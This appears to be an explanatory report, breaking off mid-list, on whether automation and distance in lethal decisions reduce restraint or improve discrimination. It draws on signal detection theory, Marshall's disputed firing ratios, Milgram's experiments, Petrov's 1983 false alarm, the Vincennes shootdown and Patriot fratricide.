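# Does removing human friction from lethal decisions reduce restraint or improve discrimination?

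## What restraint and discrimination mean and how each can be measured

Human friction is anything in people or their procedures that slows or stops a decision to kill, such as reluctance, fear, doubt or the need for someone else's approval. Over the past century, armed forces have removed some of it, first with longer-range weapons, then with cameras and screens, and recently with software that finds targets and in some cases fires at them. Soldiers, lawyers, psychologists and engineers disagree about the result. Some think killing has become easier, while others think it has become more accurate, so that fewer of the wrong people die.

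The argument is sharpest over autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets with no person approving the shot. Critics say that autonomy removes pity and reluctance. Human Rights Watch (2012), calling for a ban with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argued that people are more reluctant to harm someone they empathise with. It added that a dictator could send robots against a restive population without worrying that the troops would change sides. Defenders answer that autonomy also removes panic and revenge, which they say get civilians killed.

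In a 2013 report, Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, wrote that robots would typically not act out of revenge, panic, anger, spite, prejudice or fear, and that they do not rape. Heyns also wrote that robots lack the compassion and intuition that a decision over life and death may require. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had by then proposed an "ethical governor", software meant to keep a military robot's actions lawful.

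Both sides agree that machines lack human emotions. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) grants that autonomous weapons would not respond to threats in fear or anger, but adds that they would also lack the human inhibition against killing. The two sides disagree about whether pity, in the people who now make these decisions, saves more lives than panic and revenge take. Researchers can investigate that if they have clear definitions and a way of counting.

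### The terms

Restraint means holding back from force that one could use, whether or not the target is lawful. Discrimination means telling lawful targets from civilians and other protected people. A person can show restraint with or without discrimination. A sniper who recognises an enemy soldier and decides not to shoot shows restraint and has made no error of discrimination. A recruit who shoots at nobody because he cannot tell a fighter from a civilian shows restraint but no discrimination.

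Three changes to the decision tend to occur together, and people often blame one for the effects of another. Two of them are distance, which is how far the person who decides is from the person who may die, and mediation, which is seeing and acting through a device, such as a camera and a screen, at any distance. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, gives an example of the difference in *International humanitarian law and the use of drones in armed conflict*. Many small attack drones carry low-resolution analogue cameras, whose poor picture often makes it hard for the operator to tell lawful from unlawful targets. Because the camera causes this problem, moving the operator closer would not solve it unless the operator also looked at the target directly.

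Automation means handing part of the decision to a machine, anywhere from finding a target to firing at it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public support for military AI in nine countries, treats the degree of automation as how far authority to decide shifts from people to machines. It considers separately whether the system has a direct part in killing.

Remotely piloted weapons, such as most of the large armed drones of the 2000s and 2010s, shift very little authority from the operator to the machine. The operator may be on another continent but still identifies the target and decides to fire. The ICRC holds that the operator has the same legal duties as a pilot in a cockpit.

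A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets, which a person then approves or rejects. The worry is about how people make that decision. Automation bias means accepting the machine's output despite having evidence that should have led one to reject it. Algorithm aversion means rejecting the machine's output although it is right, or more reliable than one's own judgment. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tie both to how reliable the software is. This seems right, because relying heavily on a very good system is sensible, while relying as heavily on a poor one is a bias.

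An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes the mechanism as a match between sensor readings (heat, shape, speed, a radar signal) and a general "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The weapon need not use AI. The ICRC includes mines and the guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles, but excludes weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target someone has already chosen. Autonomous weapons differ from other weapons because the user does not choose the particular person or object that triggers the strike, and does not know exactly when or where it will happen.

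These categories are less distinct in practice. Human Rights Watch sorted weapons by whether a human is "in the loop" (the weapon fires only on command), "on the loop" (a person watches and can override) or "out of the loop". But it also described a defensive gun system whose operator has about half a second to override it. Heyns concluded that a supervisor in that position is in fact out of the loop, regardless of the official classification. Much the same is true of an analyst who approves a list of names without time to check any of them, because a person adds friction only with enough time and information to refuse.

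### What the law asks for

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, defines who counts as the wrong person to attack. Its principle of distinction, which this report calls discrimination, requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The law protects civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting. It also protects soldiers who surrender or who are too wounded or sick to fight. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The principle of precautions requires attackers to take all feasible steps to avoid civilian harm, or at least to minimise it.

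The ICRC argues that autonomous weapons make all three rules harder to follow because people must make these judgments, and no person makes any after activation. The commander therefore has to judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, across the whole area and time in which it operates. That may be manageable for a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea, since a missile remains a military objective, but a fighter can surrender between activation and impact. The ICRC concludes that using such weapons against people is difficult, if not impossible, to reconcile with distinction.

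These rules do not oblige anyone to kill a lawful target. They require discrimination but leave much of restraint, including the sniper's mercy, to conscience, orders and policy. Because proportionality allows some expected civilian deaths, a civilian's death does not prove that anyone mistook a civilian for a fighter. The attacker may have known the civilian was there.

### Separating eyesight from willingness

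If a unit kills fewer civilians after getting a new system, it may have become better at recognising them, or it may have become more cautious about firing at anyone. In the second case, it is probably also letting more enemies go. The civilian death toll alone doesn't show which change occurred.

Psychologists' standard tool for this is signal detection theory. They developed it to study perception, such as whether a listener could detect a faint tone, but it works for any task of sorting cases into two kinds. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list lie detection, medical diagnosis and jury verdicts among its uses. For a decision to shoot, the "signal" is a lawful target and the "noise" is any civilian or friendly person or object. The hit rate, H, is the share of lawful targets that the decider fires at, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the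 share of civilian or friendly people and objects that the decider fires at.

The theory assumes that each person under examination shows some amount of apparent evidence of being a target, such as a long object in the hands or a phone number on a list. Lawful targets show more on average, but a farmer carrying a shovel can look more like a fighter than a fighter who left his rifle indoors. On a graph, the evidence forms two overlapping bell curves, one for civilians and one, further to the right, for lawful targets. The decider picks a cut-off and fires at whatever lies above it. Raising the cut-off spares more civilians but also more lawful targets. The only way to hit more lawful targets *and* fewer civilians is to make the curves overlap less, with a sharper camera, better intelligence or better training.

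So there are two quantities to measure. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The threshold, written c, is how far the cut-off sits from the neutral point where the curves cross. Stanislaw and Todorov give the formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how spread out a bell curve is, and about two thirds of cases lie within one standard deviation of the middle. The z of a percentage is the point on the curve that has that percentage of cases below it. Half of all cases fall below the middle, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% fall below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. The conversion matters because the same change in percentage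 covers more distance near the ends of the curve than near the middle. Going from 98% to 99% changes z about eleven times as much as going from 50% to 51%.

A d′ of 0 means the decider cannot tell targets from civilians, and larger values mean better discrimination. A c of 0 means no bias toward firing or holding fire. Positive values mean reluctance to fire, and negative values mean readiness to fire on weak evidence.

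Juries show that restraint and discrimination can change independently. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research in which different instructions about reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, without changing how well they told the guilty from the innocent. Jurors also wanted more evidence when the sentence was severe. Rules of engagement may well affect soldiers in a similar way.

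### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and are not the error rates that journalists and researchers have reported for real targeting software. Of 1,000 people examined, 100 are lawful targets and 900 are civilians. The base rate is the share of lawful targets among those examined, here 10%.

A human crew has H = 0.70 and F = 0.10, so it hits 70 of the 100 targets and 90 of the 900 civilians. Its d′ is 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.81 before rounding, and its c is about 0.38. This crew is fairly good at telling people apart and clearly reluctant to fire, but more than half of the people it hits are civilians because civilians outnumber targets nine to one.

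A machine examines the same 1,000 people with H = 0.90 and F = 0.05, and hits 90 targets and 45 civilians. Its d′ is about 2.93 and its c about 0.18, so it discriminates much better than the crew and is also less reluctant. In this example, the better discrimination easily outweighs the lower reluctance.

If the machine's speed raises the number of people examined to 5,000 and the base rate stays at 10%, 4,500 are civilians and the machine hits 225 of them. If the 5,000 still include only 100 targets, 4,900 are civilians and it hits 245 of them.

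| Invented case | People examined | Lawful targets among them | Targets hit | Civilians hit | Civilians as share of all hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew | 1,000 | 100 | 70 | 90 | 56% |
| Machine | 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| Machine, same base rate | 5,000 | 500 | 450 | 225 | 33% |
| Machine, no extra targets | 5,000 | 100 | 90 | 245 | 73% |

The machine is the same in the second row and the last, but in the last it is used on more people. Something like the last row seems likely wherever a force has already followed up its best leads, since the people left to examine will mostly be civilians.

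A reasonable defense of the machine's result in the third row is that the crew, at its own error rates, would have hit about 579 civilians in reaching the same 450 targets. That comparison is fair if the 450 strikes were going to happen anyway. If they happen only because the machine made them quick and easy, the right comparison is with the 90 civilians the crew originally hit. Heyns made the same point about whole wars, arguing that even if autonomous weapons reduced casualties per conflict, total casualties could still rise because governments whose own troops face no danger may resort to force more often. The ICRC says decision-support systems could help planners gather information about where civilians are, but could also multiply errors at speed.

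A looser threshold can also cancel the benefit to civilians of higher sensitivity. With a d′ of 2.93 and the crew's level of caution, c = 0.38, the machine hits 86 targets and about 29 civilians. If a commander who is pleased with it loosens the settings until c falls to −0.18, it hits 95 targets and 90 civilians, the same number of civilians as the crew, even though its d′ has not changed.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, does not show most of this. The crew is right 88% of the time, but a decider who never fires is right 90% of the time, because 900 of the 1,000 are civilians. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) raises a related problem: when forensic analysts use AI to pick out suspects, a low threshold increases the risk of false accusations even where accuracy remains high.

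### Where the measure falls short

The formulas separate d′ from c only if both distributions are normal and have the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the assumption of equal spread is often doubtful, and when it fails, a change in willingness to fire can be mistaken for a change in the ability to discriminate.

Mercy also distorts these measures. The theory treats reluctance to shoot as a demand for more evidence, but a sniper who spares a recognised enemy already has enough evidence. Suppose the invented crew decides whom to shoot, then spares one in five of them. H drops to 0.56 and F to 0.08. The threshold rises to about 0.63, as it should, but d′ falls from 1.81 to about 1.56, even though the crew can tell enemies from civilians as well as before. Revenge can lower d′ too, because soldiers who knowingly shoot civilians raise F and so appear worse at recognising them than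 they are.

The main practical limitation is missing data. Calculating H and F requires knowing how many people were not shot and which of them were lawful targets. An experimenter knows this because they designed the test. After a battle or an air campaign, investigators usually know only how many people died and have disputed accounts of who they were, which is not enough to calculate d′ or c. Battlefield evidence can still suggest which of the two changed, but this requires interviews, recordings and inquiries.

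The same method can also measure how people treat advice from decision-support systems. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses only cases where a person's first judgment disagreed with the machine's. Accepting correct advice counts as a hit, and accepting wrong advice counts as a false alarm. Someone who accepts all advice has high rates of both and a d′ of zero for telling correct advice from wrong, which is extreme automation bias. Someone who rejects good advice along with bad has a high c, which indicates algorithm aversion.

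Pity raises the threshold for firing, while panic lowers it, because a frightened soldier fires on less evidence, and may well reduce sensitivity too. A machine without either could be less reluctant to kill than a calm soldier and more careful than a terrified one, so the two rival claims can both be true. Which matters more depends on how often soldiers are calm. Neither claim covers the number of decisions, which can outweigh both effects. Each finding about soldiers, drone crews or software therefore needs sorting by whether it concerns sensitivity, the threshold or the number of decisions before it counts for either side.

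## Reluctance to kill and the effect of distance, 1947 to 1995

The argument that pity saves lives in war assumes that most people, even soldiers facing an armed enemy, are reluctant to kill. Much of the support for this comes from the military historian S.L.A. Marshall and the retired officer Dave Grossman, who built on Marshall's figures. Critics of armed robots still rely on both. In *Killing Made Easy*, Sharkey cites them as evidence that soldiers resist killing, and argues that long-range weapons get around this resistance as well as the fear of dying.

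### Marshall's ratio of fire

Marshall was a Detroit newspaperman who joined the US Army's historical staff during the Second World War and finished the war as its chief historian in Europe. In *Men Against Fire* (1947) he wrote that, on average, no more than 15 percent of the men in an infantry company had fired at the enemy during an entire engagement, and 25 percent in the best companies. Even a single shot or grenade was enough to count. He thought that men on machine guns and other weapons operated by a crew fired reliably, and that the problem was with individual riflemen.

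Marshall offered several explanations, including fear and a habit of letting others do the work, but the one that lasted was moral. He believed that a normal man has an "inner and usually unrealized resistance toward killing a fellow man" and will not take a life if he can avoid the responsibility. If he was right, this resistance was strong enough to keep the average rifleman from firing even when an enemy was shooting at him.

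Marshall said he knew this from group interviews. After a confused night battle on Makin Island in the Pacific in November 1943, he questioned the survivors together over four days until their accounts agreed. He wrote in *Men Against Fire* that he had since interviewed about 400 rifle companies.

By the early 1950s the army's infantry school required students to read Marshall's *Men Against Fire*. Hughes (1991), reviewing the book, points out that most of it is about isolation on a dispersed battlefield, which Marshall wanted to overcome by training men to fight in small groups of comrades. In *SLAM-FEST* (Ford, Engen and colleagues, 2021), the historian Matthew Ford writes that Marshall's slogan helped weapons engineers argue for technical changes against an infantry establishment that prided itself on marksmanship. Marshall reported that 55 percent of men fired their weapons in Korea and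 nearly all did in Vietnam. Grossman later gave much of the credit for this increase to firing ranges where man-shaped targets popped up in place of bullseyes.

If every silhouette on a range is an enemy, a recruit learns to fire sooner but gets no practice telling enemies from other people. Such training would lower the threshold for firing without improving sensitivity. An anecdote from Vietnam suggests what this could look like. American Heritage's *The Secret of the Soldiers Who Didn't Shoot* describes a new American lieutenant who walked into an ambush in 1971 with experienced South Vietnamese troops. The troops took cover and tried to get their bearings, while the lieutenant jumped up and began emptying his rifle. He explained afterwards that his instructors had told him only a quarter of soldiers fire, so he had to set an example.

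### The missing records

Roger Spiller, a historian at the US Army's Combat Studies Institute, looked for Marshall's data in the 1980s and couldn't find it. American Heritage recounts that the number of companies Marshall said he had interviewed rose from about 400 in his book to 603 in his lectures, then fell to "something over 500" in 1957. Marshall's stated method took at least two days per company. Spiller calculated that even 400 companies would have kept Marshall interviewing until October or November 1946, but Marshall had gone home in 1945. Marshall's surviving notebooks contain no tallies. John Westover, the assistant who sat in on most of the European interviews, did not remember Marshall ever asking who had fired. Spiller concluded that Marshall's systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention".

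Chambers (2003), in *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, found another witness, Frank Brennan, who had escorted Marshall to front-line bunkers in Korea in 1953. Marshall would talk to about half a dozen men for an hour or two, taking few notes. Firing came up, but he did not ask every man about it. Chambers thinks the famous figure was "probably a guess". Brennan saw only a few of these sessions, two years after the visit that produced the 55 percent, so his account is not direct evidence about either number. Still, the supposed improvement between the two wars rests on Marshall's impressions both times, so it is hard to treat as a measured effect of training.

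At Makin, the battle that Marshall definitely did reconstruct in detail, some soldiers fired far too readily. In the army's account, which two colleagues edited from his manuscript, an engineer ran along the shore shouting that there were 150 Japanese in the trees. Soldiers fired at the trees and bushes, and shouted orders to cease fire had no effect even after the engineer admitted he had seen nobody. Citing Marshall's memoir, Engen (2011) says in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* that Marshall set this incident aside because he had already decided that too little firing was the real problem.

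Robert Engen, a Canadian military historian, also checked whether Marshall's "universal" pattern held in an army that fought the same enemy with similar equipment. In *Canadians under fire* he analysed questionnaires from more than 150 Canadian infantry officers with recent combat experience. When the officers commented on the volume of rifle fire, they typically complained that there was too much, and none mentioned men who failed to shoot. British and Canadian weapons specialists interviewed officers and private soldiers in over 100 rifle companies in 1944 and 1945, and do not seem to have noticed widespread non-firing either.

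This evidence also has weaknesses. The respondents were captains, majors and lieutenant colonels, according to History News Network's *Historian analyzes Second World War surveys*, and officers of those ranks do not see what each rifleman does in combat. Engen concedes that silence in the weapons reports is not positive evidence. The Canadian material makes a universal figure of 15 percent very hard to believe, but it doesn't supply a better one, and nobody appears to have counted how many soldiers fired.

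Some American reports independent of Marshall did complain about infantrymen who held their fire, so he may have found a real problem in some companies at some times. Hughes, an operations analyst, defends the book on roughly these grounds and treats the percentage as a way to draw attention to isolation. That may be fair to Marshall, but it doesn't support quoting the percentage as a measurement of how often conscience kept soldiers from firing.

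### Why a soldier might not fire

Even if Marshall's figure were right, he could at best have learned what each company did in one action, as Engen points out, so he could not have known whether the same men held back every time, or why. Engen lists other reasons that are better documented than an inborn resistance to killing: fear, exhaustion, shirking, an informal truce with the enemy opposite, orders, or having nothing to shoot at.

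Canadian infantry training encouraged men to wait before firing, because a shot gave away their position and nervous recruits wasted ammunition. An army training memorandum of May 1944 told soldiers to "wait – wait and again wait even if you are frantically excited". Defenders often held their fire until the attackers were close.

These causes imply different things about a soldier's threshold for firing. A soldier who never sees an enemy has made no decision, so his not firing is no evidence of his threshold. A soldier under orders to wait has a high threshold for tactical reasons, and the delay may give him a better look at whoever is coming. Fear can stop one man from firing and make another shoot at bushes. Only someone who has an enemy in his sights, is free and able to fire, and still doesn't would show the reluctance Marshall had in mind. His ratio doesn't separate these cases. It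 also leaves out civilians, so it provides no false-alarm rate and can't show whether the riflemen who didn't fire were better at recognising an enemy than those who did.

### Milgram's four distances

In experiments at Yale in 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram watched people decide whether to hurt someone. An experimenter told a volunteer "teacher" to give a "learner" an electric shock for each mistake, raising the voltage each time up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. When the teacher hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. Milgram ran four versions, each with 40 volunteers, that varied how close the learner was to the teacher.

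| Version | Where the learner was | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | Next room, pounding on the wall but not crying out | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Voice feedback | Next room, with audible protests | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Proximity | Same room, a few feet away | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Touch | Same room, with the teacher holding his hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |

Milgram (1963) reported the 26 in the remote version, and Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, confirmed the counts for all versions against his handwritten data sheets. Hearing the learner protest changed the count by one person. The count fell much more when the learner was in the room. With groups this small, the differences between the first two rows and between the last two could easily be due to chance.

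Milgram compared the remote teacher to a bombardier, who knows that his bombs kill people but does not feel it. He also suggested that it may be harder to hurt someone who is watching, and that a victim in the room could become an ally against the experimenter.

Because Milgram ran the versions at different times and compared them afterwards, something besides distance might have differed. Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) describes an experiment in which Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb removed that problem by randomly assigning 160 people to four room layouts. For ethical reasons they stopped at 150 volts. With the learner in the same room, 57 of 80 people obeyed to the end, compared with 70 of 80 when the learner was elsewhere. The experimenter's position mattered about as much: 69 of 80 obeyed when he was in the room and 59 of 80 when he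 wasn't. (The two pairs of totals differ by one person, presumably by mistake.) So the effect of distance holds up, at least for mild shocks.

It is only part of the story, though. Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 of Milgram's versions, covering 740 people, and found that closeness to the learner still reduced obedience after they allowed for the other differences. Some of those other differences had enormous effects:

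- When teachers could choose the voltage themselves, 1 of 40 went to the maximum.
- When two fellow teachers refused to continue, 4 of 40 did.
- When the learner was a friend or relative, 3 of 20 did, though he was in another room.
- When someone else gave the shocks and the participant only read out the questions, 37 of 40 carried on to the end.

The first of these results, that almost nobody gave the highest shock when left to themselves, is better evidence of a reluctance to hurt people than anything in Marshall. Colleagues who refused acted as friction and made restraint much easier, but an authority giving orders overcame it. Replacing a chain of people with a machine could therefore remove some pressure to kill along with some objections to it, and these experiments can't show which effect would be larger in a real unit.

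Psychologists still disagree about why Milgram's participants obeyed. Milgram thought they came to see themselves as the experimenter's instrument and no longer felt fully responsible. Researchers have since tested this idea by studying soldiers' sense of agency. Doliński and Grzyb instead describe a teacher who wants to avoid both hurting the learner and letting down the experimenter, who has paid him and gone to some trouble. He tends to spare whichever of them is nearer. Both accounts fit the effect of distance reasonably well.

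Some participants may also not have believed the shocks were real. Haslam and colleagues note widespread scepticism, and recordings show that the experimenter often pressed people harder than the published script allowed. Disbelief would be easier to sustain with the learner behind a wall. Moving him into the room would then have given participants better evidence that he was suffering, so the extra refusals may reflect that evidence as well as greater reluctance.

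Teachers in Milgram's obedience experiments were less willing to hurt a learner who was physically closer, which looks like a higher threshold for causing harm. They never had to work out who the learner was. If we count every learner as a protected person, the obedience rates are all false-alarm rates, and they fell from 65 percent to 30 percent as the learner was brought closer. The experiments included no lawful targets, so there is no hit rate, and neither sensitivity (d′) nor response bias (c) can be calculated.

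### Grossman's curve

Grossman, a US Army officer who had taught psychology at West Point, made distance central to *On Killing* (1995). In his best-known graph, resistance to killing falls as distance increases, from hand-to-hand range through the knife, bayonet, pistol and rifle to artillery and bomber crews. The curve is a hypothesis, with no numbers on either axis, and the evidence is much better for some parts of it than for others.

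Milgram's experiments cover the shortest distances, the few metres between touching someone and sitting in the next room. They at least counted people's decisions, though these were about giving shocks, not killing. For rifle range, Grossman relied on Marshall and on physical evidence such as the 27,574 muskets that soldiers left on the field at Gettysburg in 1863. Sharkey repeats Grossman's figures that 90 percent were still loaded and that one held 23 charges. Grossman reads this as evidence that men pretended to fight. But a soldier waiting for an order to fire also holds a loaded musket, and one who doesn't notice a misfire in the noise will ram a new charge on top of the old one. A soldier who loaded 23 charges may have been horrified at the thought of killing, or only afraid for himself.

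The hit rates that the British historian Richard Holmes collected have the same problem. At Wissembourg in 1870, French soldiers fired 48,000 rounds at Germans crossing open fields and hit 404. American forces in Vietnam fired an estimated 50,000 bullets for each enemy killed. Some of these men may have aimed high on purpose. Holmes describes a British lieutenant in the First World War who went along the trench hitting his men with his sword to make them fire low. But poor marksmanship, or shooting to keep the enemy's head down, would also produce low hit rates. And if Marshall was right that nearly everyone fired in Vietnam, firing rates and hit rates can't both be reliable measures of willingness to kill, because they suggest opposite conclusions about the same war.

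On long-range killing, Grossman pointed out that artillery caused most of the deaths in European wars and the American Civil War. But shells kill more people than bullets for reasons unrelated to the gunner's conscience, and gunners also work in crews, often out of the enemy's sight. To show that distance reduced their reluctance, one would need to know how often gunners and riflemen refused a shot they could have taken, which casualty totals don't include.

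Grossman's own historical material also contains a large exception to his curve. He cites the nineteenth-century French officer Ardant du Picq, who observed that most deaths in ancient battles came when the winners chased the losers. Those killings happened at arm's length, where the curve shows the most resistance. Grossman answers that distance can be psychological as well as physical. This may well be true, and Milgram's results with friends and relatives fit it, but then physical range alone no longer predicts much. A simpler explanation is that soldiers have less to fear from a man who is running away than from one who is fighting back.

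In *Killing for their Country* (2008), Engen went further and argued that evolutionary biology and psychology give little support to an innate resistance to killing, and that military history gives little either once Marshall's work is set aside. He did not claim that everyone can kill. His conclusion seems right for Marshall's riflemen but too strong for people in general, since few of Milgram's teachers chose the highest shock when nobody told them to. Still, reluctance to hurt a harmless stranger in a laboratory is very different from reluctance to shoot an armed enemy, who may kill you if you wait.

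Even if the curve were correct, it would describe only the threshold. Distance also affects sensitivity. For example, a gunner firing over a hill can't see whether the people he is firing at are soldiers, whatever he feels about killing them. The drone crews whom Campo later interviewed worked far from their targets but watched them on video, so a curve based only on physical distance can't show whether they belong at its near or far end. In 1995 it was still natural to assume that someone far away would see little.

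## Air defence crews, fear and automatic warnings, 1983 to 2003

By the 1980s, a radar operator on a warship could read the height and speed of an unseen aircraft 40 miles away, but nothing on the screen showed who was on board. Unlike the drone operators who later misread scenes from another continent, air defence crews were often in danger themselves, and waiting too long to fire could kill them. Writers on automation often cite incidents involving these crews as evidence that people judge either better or worse than machines.

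### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that received warnings from Soviet satellites. Tensions were high because the United States was planning to deploy new missiles in Europe and NATO was organising a military exercise (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). A siren went off, and the computer reported an American missile launch and rated the alert's reliability as "highest". It then reported four more launches and changed the alert from "launch" to "missile strike". Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* that no rule limited how long he could think, but that he knew every second mattered to the leadership.

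Petrov had reasons to doubt the alert. His main job was fine-tuning the warning system's software, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), and the system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. He had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, not five. Ground radar showed nothing, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016). In less than five minutes, and largely on a guess, he judged the launch report false and told his superiors. RFE/RL reports that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as a launch, and that the program meant to filter out such reflections had failed.

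It is less clear that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. An alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. Pavel Podvig writes on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022) that the Soviet Union did not plan to launch its missiles on a warning alone, and had organised its forces to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards. Even if Podvig is right, Petrov did something valuable by stopping a false report from going any further at a very bad moment.

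Petrov was also deciding whether to endorse a warning, not whether to kill anyone himself. He set a high threshold, but he had evidence the computer didn't use, including his knowledge of its faults. An equally cautious officer who knew nothing about the software might well have passed the warning on.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus left Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. Military aircraft also used Bandar Abbas airport. The ship's Aegis combat system, which uses radar and computers to track many aircraft at once, detected the Airbus 47 nautical miles away. About seven minutes later the crew shot it down with two missiles, killing 290 people.

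The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes the inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's magnetic tapes, which recorded the system's data second by second.

The crew had reason to expect an attack. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, USS Stark, by mistake. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and there were intelligence warnings of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend. In the previous month, American ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft by radio. Only two were airliners, although more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf every week. From that experience, a crew would have learned that any aircraft it challenged was probably military.

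An operator entered the Airbus as "unknown-assumed enemy". A second operator then queried its transponder, the radio device that answers with an identifying code. The Airbus sent a civilian-type code throughout its flight. But the second operator had to adjust his equipment's listening range by hand, and he left it on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. The reply he saw probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there. It matched a code that Iranian F-14s used, and he announced an F-14. One officer, who could see the aircraft slowly climbing, jumped up and said it might be commercial. Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

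The ship sent repeated warnings and got no answer. Fogarty thought that the pilot, busy with the climb, was probably not listening to the distress frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. Rogers had said he would fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he held off at that distance because the ship had detected no electronic emissions to suggest a fighter.

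Then, at around 15 miles, the sailor relaying tracking data over the ship's internal circuit began to report that the aircraft was descending, and by the end he was yelling. The tapes show that it climbed throughout, from about 11,000 feet when these reports began to almost 13,000 when the first missile left the ship. Rogers's adviser on air threats had the correct height on a console in front of him but passed on the false report without looking. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said afterwards. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire.

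Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain how trained people could report the opposite of their own data. They suggested scenario fulfilment, in which people read data as confirming an attack they already expect. The sailor was certain that an F-14 was attacking, and an attacker would be likely to dive. Fogarty concluded that the sailor seemed to have distorted the data in "an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario".

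This is plausible, but Fogarty also thought it "entirely possible" that the cause was more mundane. The sailor may have called out only the range, which kept falling, and others may have mistaken it for the height, or he may have confused the two figures on his screen. The crew's testimony doesn't settle the question. Several men remembered a height of 7,800 feet, and one couldn't get the number out of his mind, but the aircraft was at that height 33 seconds after the missiles struck, as it fell into the sea.

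Senior officers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of it may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the aircraft was still approaching, unidentified and silent. Crowe held that Rogers had every right to suspect the aircraft "until proved otherwise". That is a very low threshold for firing, since an airliner whose pilot doesn't hear the warnings has almost no way to prove it is harmless. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe first told the public the aircraft was diving, outside its air corridor and flying at over 500 miles an hour. Fogarty's findings contradicted him on all three points.

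The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, watched the same aircraft and decided it was no threat. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as an airliner. This is the best evidence in the inquiry that fear affected the outcome, but the comparison is imperfect because the aircraft was flying straight at the Vincennes and was going to pass the Sides at a distance.

### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

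In a common version of the story, Aegis was right and the crew overruled it. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and presents the case as an example of algorithm aversion.

The Navy's inquiry does not support this. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell one type of aircraft from another, and that people still had to make that judgement. The ship's radar operators could not tell an aircraft's size. Aegis had the correct height, speed and transponder code, but any aircraft can send a civilian-type code, and Iranian military aircraft had sometimes sent one and flown along civilian routes.

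A weaker claim holds up. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. But nobody on the Vincennes rejected a machine's verdict, because the system gave none. People Rogers trusted told him a false height, and the large screen in front of him could not display height. Fogarty recommended redesigning the screen. *Machine Failing* (2024) gives such faults more weight, arguing that flaws in software development contributed to this shootdown and to those by Patriot batteries 15 years later.

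### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and incoming missiles. An operator must authorise each engagement in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), a psychologist with more than 35 years' experience in army air defence, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in much more crowded airspace, and the army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control every step.

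On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for ballistic missiles when a British Tornado jet began its descent towards a nearby base. The computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew saw a symbol coming directly at them. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) attributes the error to several things going wrong together:

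- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, so they were very broad.
- The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder did not reply, probably because of a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning.
- The battery lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
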